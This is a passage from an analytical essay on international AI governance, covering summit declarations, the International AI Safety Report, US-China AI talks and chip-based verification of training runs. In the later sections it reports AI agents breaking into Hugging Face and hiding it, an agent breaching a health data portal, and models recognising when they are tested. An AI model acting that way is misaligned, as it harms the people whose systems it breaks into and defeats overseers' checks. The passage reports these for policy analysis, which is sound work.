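The wording of these texts does not show why governments adopted them, and some drafters may simply have copied a good list of risks. An expert quoted by China Daily praised Framework 2.0 for aligning with international norms and responding to "consensus concepts such as trustworthy AI and AI for good". That reason concerns China's standing in the world rather than whether the concepts are right. But China Daily is written for foreigners, so one would expect it to print such a reason whatever the drafters believed.

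Sheehan and Singer therefore ask whom the framework was written for. Its official English translation and calls for international cooperation suggest a foreign audience. However, the authorities released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week, where China presented a different initiative. The first version had also led to a draft plan for Chinese technical standards within four months. Sheehan and Singer conclude that the framework is mainly for domestic use and is therefore more likely to reflect what Chinese experts think. That inference is reasonable for the experts, but China's leaders may rank the risks quite differently, and the country's binding AI rules have so far focused mainly on political content.

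Binding rules are better evidence of a government's commitment than guidance is, because the government gives something up by issuing them, but they do not prove that developers manage risk well in practice. *Global AI Governance Overview* says that the EU's code requires tiers and thresholds but gives developers too little guidance on building a working risk management system from them. A developer could produce all the required documents and still set its threshold for unacceptable risk so high that no model would ever reach it.

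China's internet regulator publishes lists of the generative AI services it has registered, but not of those it has rejected, so outsiders cannot tell how often its rules have stopped a release.

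## Evidence from AI diplomacy

Governments write domestic AI rules mainly for their own developers, but a summit declaration must also be acceptable to other governments. Declarations are therefore better evidence of what states with different worldviews will agree to say. Governments negotiated four on AI between 2023 and 2026, and shared values poorly predict which governments signed each one.

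### Four summits

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Signed | Serious harm from the most capable systems |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Thresholds for severe risk |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | Refused | Refused | Signed | Open, inclusive and sustainable AI |
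| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries and organisations | Signed | Signed | Signed | Sharing the benefits of AI |

The Bletchley Declaration warned that the most capable AI systems could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", through misuse or because people lose control of them. It left each country to write its own policies to suit its circumstances. This is the reverse of an incompletely theorised agreement, because the governments agreed on why they should act but left open what they would do. On the summit's second day, a smaller group of about ten countries and the EU, which did not include China, took up the concrete proposal that governments should help to test new models before release.

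In Seoul, ministers promised to work out thresholds for severe risks from AI systems, such as helping amateurs make biological weapons or evading human oversight. They meant to have proposals ready for Paris, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. Sixteen companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or release a system if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. One was Zhipu AI of Beijing, although the Chinese government did not sign the ministers' statement. A company that wants foreign customers has a reason to sign that its government may lack, and it can easily keep to limits it sets itself.

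The Paris statement covered access to AI and its energy use much more than catastrophe. Britain said the text lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not adequately address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned in his Paris speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain thought the text did too little, while the Americans disliked the direction such texts were taking. The British prime minister's office denied that it had followed Washington. Both governments share liberal values with France, which hosted the summit, but they refused a text that China accepted.

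An election is also enough to explain the American refusal, as with Britain and landmines in 1997. President Biden's officials had signed in Bletchley and Seoul, and President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit, so the new position had little to do with anyone changing their mind.

A year later in New Delhi, the Trump administration did sign a voluntary declaration calling for AI that is "secure, trustworthy and robust". Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said at the same summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI.

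The number of signatories roughly tripled from Bletchley to New Delhi, largely because more countries were invited. The hosts at Bletchley had invited fewer than thirty. More than 80 signatories would be well past the one-third of states at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to reach its tipping point, but the text had changed as well. The view that had spread by 2026 was that AI should be trustworthy and benefit everyone, which hardly any government had ever disputed. The more specific norm, that developers should hold back systems above some level of danger, had its widest governmental support in Seoul, and the ministers there never specified the level.

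### Shared facts

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a scientific report, which may matter more than their declaration. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, with advice from people nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, India, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia. The report summarises evidence on what AI systems can do and how they could cause harm. It deliberately recommends no policies, so a government can accept everything in it without agreeing to any rule.

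The forewords by two ministers illustrate this. Kanishka Narayan of Britain hopes that a shared understanding of AI will build trust and help people adopt it. Ashwini Vaishnaw of India connects safety with inclusion and asks for fair access to computing power and data. He also endorses dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer decides in advance what it will do if a system has a certain ability. Ministers discussed these ideas in Seoul, so the Indian government has at least learned to use them. The forewords are weak evidence of agreement, though, because forewords are usually polite and address the contents of the report they introduce.

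The United States nominated somebody for the first edition of the report but is not on the list of nominating countries for the later one. A report that many governments trust can still settle arguments among them, but most of the leading developers are American. American scientists helped write the report, so it lacks the US government's commitment rather than American expertise.

Scientists have also tried to agree without their governments. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together senior Chinese and Western researchers since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things. At later meetings in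 Venice and Shanghai, the researchers asked for ways to check that developers respect such limits.

The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 was less ambitious. More than a hundred researchers from eleven countries agreed on what to study: how to assess risks, how to build trustworthy systems, and how to control them after release. Its main argument for cooperation was that rivals gain from some of the same research. Competing aircraft makers, for example, share safety information because a crash hurts them all. Rivals can accept this argument without a common worldview, or even much goodwill.

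The same people were behind several of these documents, so the documents are not fully independent confirmations of one another. Yoshua Bengio chairs the international report and took part in both the dialogues and the Singapore meeting. Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who helped to start the dialogues, are senior advisers to the report. Hearing from these scientists three times will not teach much to a government that already trusts them or win over one that distrusts them. The organisers also mostly invited researchers who were already worried about AI. The dialogues are therefore good evidence that Chinese and Western experts can fear the same things, but little evidence of how many do. UNESCO's letters from philosophers had the same limitation.

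### Shared tests

National AI safety institutes have run the same tests together. In November 2024, nine countries, including Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, formed a network of these institutes with the EU. In one exercise, they tested two models with several thousand prompts in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker in languages other than English. An earlier exercise had shown that laboratories could get different scores for the same model because of small differences in method, such as how many attempts they allowed the model.

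This work is dull, but it would help governments A and B from the earlier example. If their testers have tested a model together and traced a disagreement to a software setting, B has less reason to suspect a trick the next time their results differ.

The tests required little of the participants, however. Anyone could already download the models, so no developer had to reveal a secret, and China was not a member of the network. The United States and Britain did test unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI together in late 2024, but they are close allies that have long shared intelligence. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and now describes itself as a network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, which suggests that its members found it easier to agree on methods than on the word "safety".

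### The United Nations

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI, and each co-sponsored the other's. The American resolution was about safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one was about helping poorer countries build their own. In August 2025 the Assembly created, without a vote, a panel of 40 scientists to assess the evidence on AI and an annual Global Dialogue where every government could discuss that evidence. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI and told it not to prescribe policies.

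Even so, the United States voted against the panel's membership in February 2026. Paraguay was the only other country to vote against, while 117 voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. His government objected to the UN as the source of findings about AI, not to any particular finding, since the panel had not made any. Because the dispute is about the reference point itself, the usual remedy of better evidence would not resolve it.

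Rivalry with China, which favours the UN, is not enough to explain why the American government has already rejected the authority of the UN's AI panel. America's allies favour the UN nearly as much, and most of them voted for the panel. Bengio and colleagues have meanwhile narrowed their own report to risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, partly to complement the UN's work. If that division holds, the UN panel will cover more of what concerns most governments.

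### One channel with two names

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI but reached no agreement. The talks that led to a new channel took place in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes the commerce ministry as calling them the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade mechanism. Two trade negotiators, Vice Premier He Lifeng and the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

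Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the meeting. Something other than the leaders' conversation therefore persuaded the governments to set one up.

Afterwards the two governments described their agreement in almost the same words, except for the dialogue's name. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. China's foreign ministry called it the China-US AI Dialogue. Both said it would be used to exchange views on risks and benefits, and that there would also be a channel for reporting incidents.

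Trump thinks "artificial intelligence" is a bad name and wants to replace it. The White House said that he and Xi had agreed to his term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Mint's *US-China AI hotline* quotes a more careful statement from China's foreign ministry, which said that China "respects the US side's wording". Diplomats use this kind of phrase when they do not intend to adopt a term themselves.

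Both sides know that Trump means AI in general when he says "superintelligence," so each can use whichever name suits it at home. The difference could matter in principle, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and by that definition there has never been a superintelligence incident to report.

Both governments use the word "incident", but it is unclear what it covers. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asks whether it includes a stolen model, a break-in carried out with AI or a market crash. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that he expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The consultant Paul Triolo, quoted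 in the same article, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need to agree when one must tell the other.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said he expected an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But the news from Shenzhen was Bessent's statement to an American television channel that both presidents wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that China's foreign ministry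 said only that AI should remain under human control, and mentioned no limits on military systems.

When a reporter asked Trump what he meant by the minimal safeguards that he and Xi favoured, he replied that they had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. UDN reported that officials from both countries were due to hold the next AI dialogue on 27 November, again under the trade mechanism. It is unclear whether that meeting went ahead.

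### Looking for persuasion

The table applies Ulbert and colleagues' five signs of persuasion to the American signature in New Delhi and to the channel with China. The signs are harder to read here than in the original cases because the private records are closed, so the table relies on what governments did and said in public.

| Sign of persuasion | American signature in New Delhi | American–Chinese channel |
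|---|---|---|
| The more powerful parties lose | No, the text suited the United States | No, neither side gave up anything it is known to have wanted |
| The result goes beyond what the parties wanted at first | No | Perhaps, if the understanding on military AI is firm |
| Aims and reasons change together | No, Kratsios repeated the old objection | Only slightly: Trump favoured minimal safeguards but still opposed regulation |
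| An open concession that no outside event explains | No concession | No, security incidents and trade talks are both possible causes |
| Parties end up giving similar explanations | No | Partly, in general statements about risk and human control |

The New Delhi case shows no persuasion, because the text changed after Paris and the American position did not. Social pressure does not explain the signature well either. The same administration had voted almost alone against the UN panel earlier that month, and in Paris it had refused a text that about sixty others signed, so it evidently doesn't mind being in a minority. Interest is a better explanation, since signing a voluntary text was an easy courtesy to the host. India is a huge market, the American delegation used the summit to promote exports of American AI, and that week India joined an American-led group on supply chains for chips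 and minerals.

The evidence from the channel with China is less clear, and the strongest hint of a changed position is the understanding on military AI. In February 2026, 35 countries at a conference in Spain endorsed principles for military AI that included human responsibility for weapons, but the United States and China did not join them. By November, according to Bessent, both presidents held a similar view. But the idea was not new to Beijing, since Biden and Xi had agreed in 2024 that humans should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. The two governments may also have disliked the February text for reasons unrelated to human control. And if the understanding exists only in one minister's television interview, it may not amount to a position.

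Both governments had material reasons to want a friendly meeting. Washington had tightened its controls on advanced chips just before Shenzhen. The economist Alicia García Herrero, in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, thinks this gave Beijing a reason to stay close to Trump, whom it considers less hostile than others in his administration. Beijing gives up fairly little by talking about AI safety for this purpose. Chan similarly argues that Trump can risk the discussions because he is confident of America's lead. Both governments also valued the trade truce, and the same people negotiated about tariffs and AI, which suggests that the two issues were connected.

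Rivalry explains the limits of the agreement better than its existence. If each government wanted only to get ahead, neither would warn the other of anything. But rivals can share an interest in preventing a war that neither intends, and they can act on it without persuading each other of anything. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963 while still disagreeing about communism. Rivalry helps explain why the channel came without limits on what developers may build. Chris McGuire, a former American security official quoted in VOA's report on the channel, suspects that September's modest results were already near the most that the relationship would allow.

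Social pressure probably played a smaller part. Bessent spoke of showing that competing nations can meet "the responsibilities of leadership", and China likes to appear as a responsible power, as it did when it signed the nuclear test ban. In November China also joined the Netherlands in supporting multilateral rules for military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. However, chips seem to come up in almost every episode of this diplomacy, including this one. The same joint statement dealt with export controls, and the Netherlands makes chip-making machines that China wants.

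The other possible cause is that events changed officials' beliefs. During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Officials who had thought such incidents far-fetched would have had reason to reconsider, whatever their values. That would be a real change of belief, but the incidents would have caused it, rather than anyone promoting a norm.

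The two governments had already talked about AI in 2024, so the incidents cannot explain why they wanted to talk, though they may explain why the governments chose a channel for incidents. To find out, historians would need to see whether officials cited the break-ins or the tariffs when they argued the case inside their own governments.

### Checking compliance or agreeing on the danger

If persuasion is this rare, one view is that governments should spend less effort convincing each other that AI is dangerous and more developing ways to catch anyone who breaks an agreement.

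The history of arms control supports this. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections, and the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, went on to run the largest secret germ weapons programme in history. Neither its signature nor anything its diplomats had said about the horror of such weapons was evidence that it would comply. In contrast, the two superpowers kept to limits on missiles for years while disagreeing about nearly everything else, partly because each could count the other's launchers by satellite.

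Convincing rival governments that a certain kind of AI system could escape control may also not be enough by itself to make them stop building it. A government that stops while its rival secretly continues still faces the danger and loses its lead. The more convinced it is that such systems are powerful, the more it fears being second. Convincing both governments of the danger could therefore make the race worse, unless each can see that the other has stopped.

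For AI, some of the checking could rely on hardware, because training the largest models takes many thousands of specialised chips. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that these chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and inspectors would check whether the snapshots on a sample of chips matched it. The sample could be small. Suppose a developer declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If each of the 1,000 has kept a snapshot of that run, inspectors who check 300 chips at random have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

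That works only for chips inspectors know about, so someone would also have to track who buys them. It would show how much training a developer had done, but not what the finished system can do. Inspectors need tests to learn that, but Bengio and colleagues report that pre-release tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested. An inspector can therefore confirm that a developer ran the agreed test honestly and still learn little about the system.

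The opposing view is that countries must agree to some extent about the danger before inspections can happen. Inspections have a downside for the country that allows them, since foreigners may learn its secrets. Suppose a government counts this downside as 5 units of harm and a disaster as 100, and inspections would reliably prevent the disaster. If the government puts the chance of disaster at 10%, inspections would prevent 10 units of expected harm, which is more than 5, so it should accept them. If it puts the chance at 2%, they would prevent only 2 units, so it should refuse. Short of threats or payment, the only way to get such a government to accept inspections may be to persuade it that the risk is higher than it thinks.

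*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by China's state broadcaster, suggests that the November dialogue between China and the US on AI should begin with a common classification of risks. It argues that the two governments have nothing to coordinate if they define "major risk" differently. Only after agreeing on a classification could they settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen to a government that fails to report one.

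This is right about definitions but overstates how much agreement the task needs. Human control of military AI is an example. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. They have not said whether a commander must approve every strike or only the operation as a whole, and an inspector cannot check compliance without knowing which. But the governments could settle that question while disagreeing about why machines should not decide and how likely a machine is to start a war.

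They also don't need to be equally worried. In the example above, both governments accept inspections as long as each puts the chance of disaster above 5%, even if one says 6% and the other 60%. The first government's support would be more fragile, since it would leave after a little good news or a particularly embarrassing inspection. Governments still have to be persuaded that the risk exceeds a low threshold, but they don't have to share a worldview.

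Measures less demanding than inspections are easier to start with. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri proposes that the dialogue next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. A natural first step would be the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected. If Chinese officials know how an American laboratory tests for a dangerous ability, they can base their judgment of its next warning on more than their opinion of Washington. But a detailed account of such a test can also show how to pass it or how to build the dangerous ability, so each government will be tempted to share only the methods it no longer needs.
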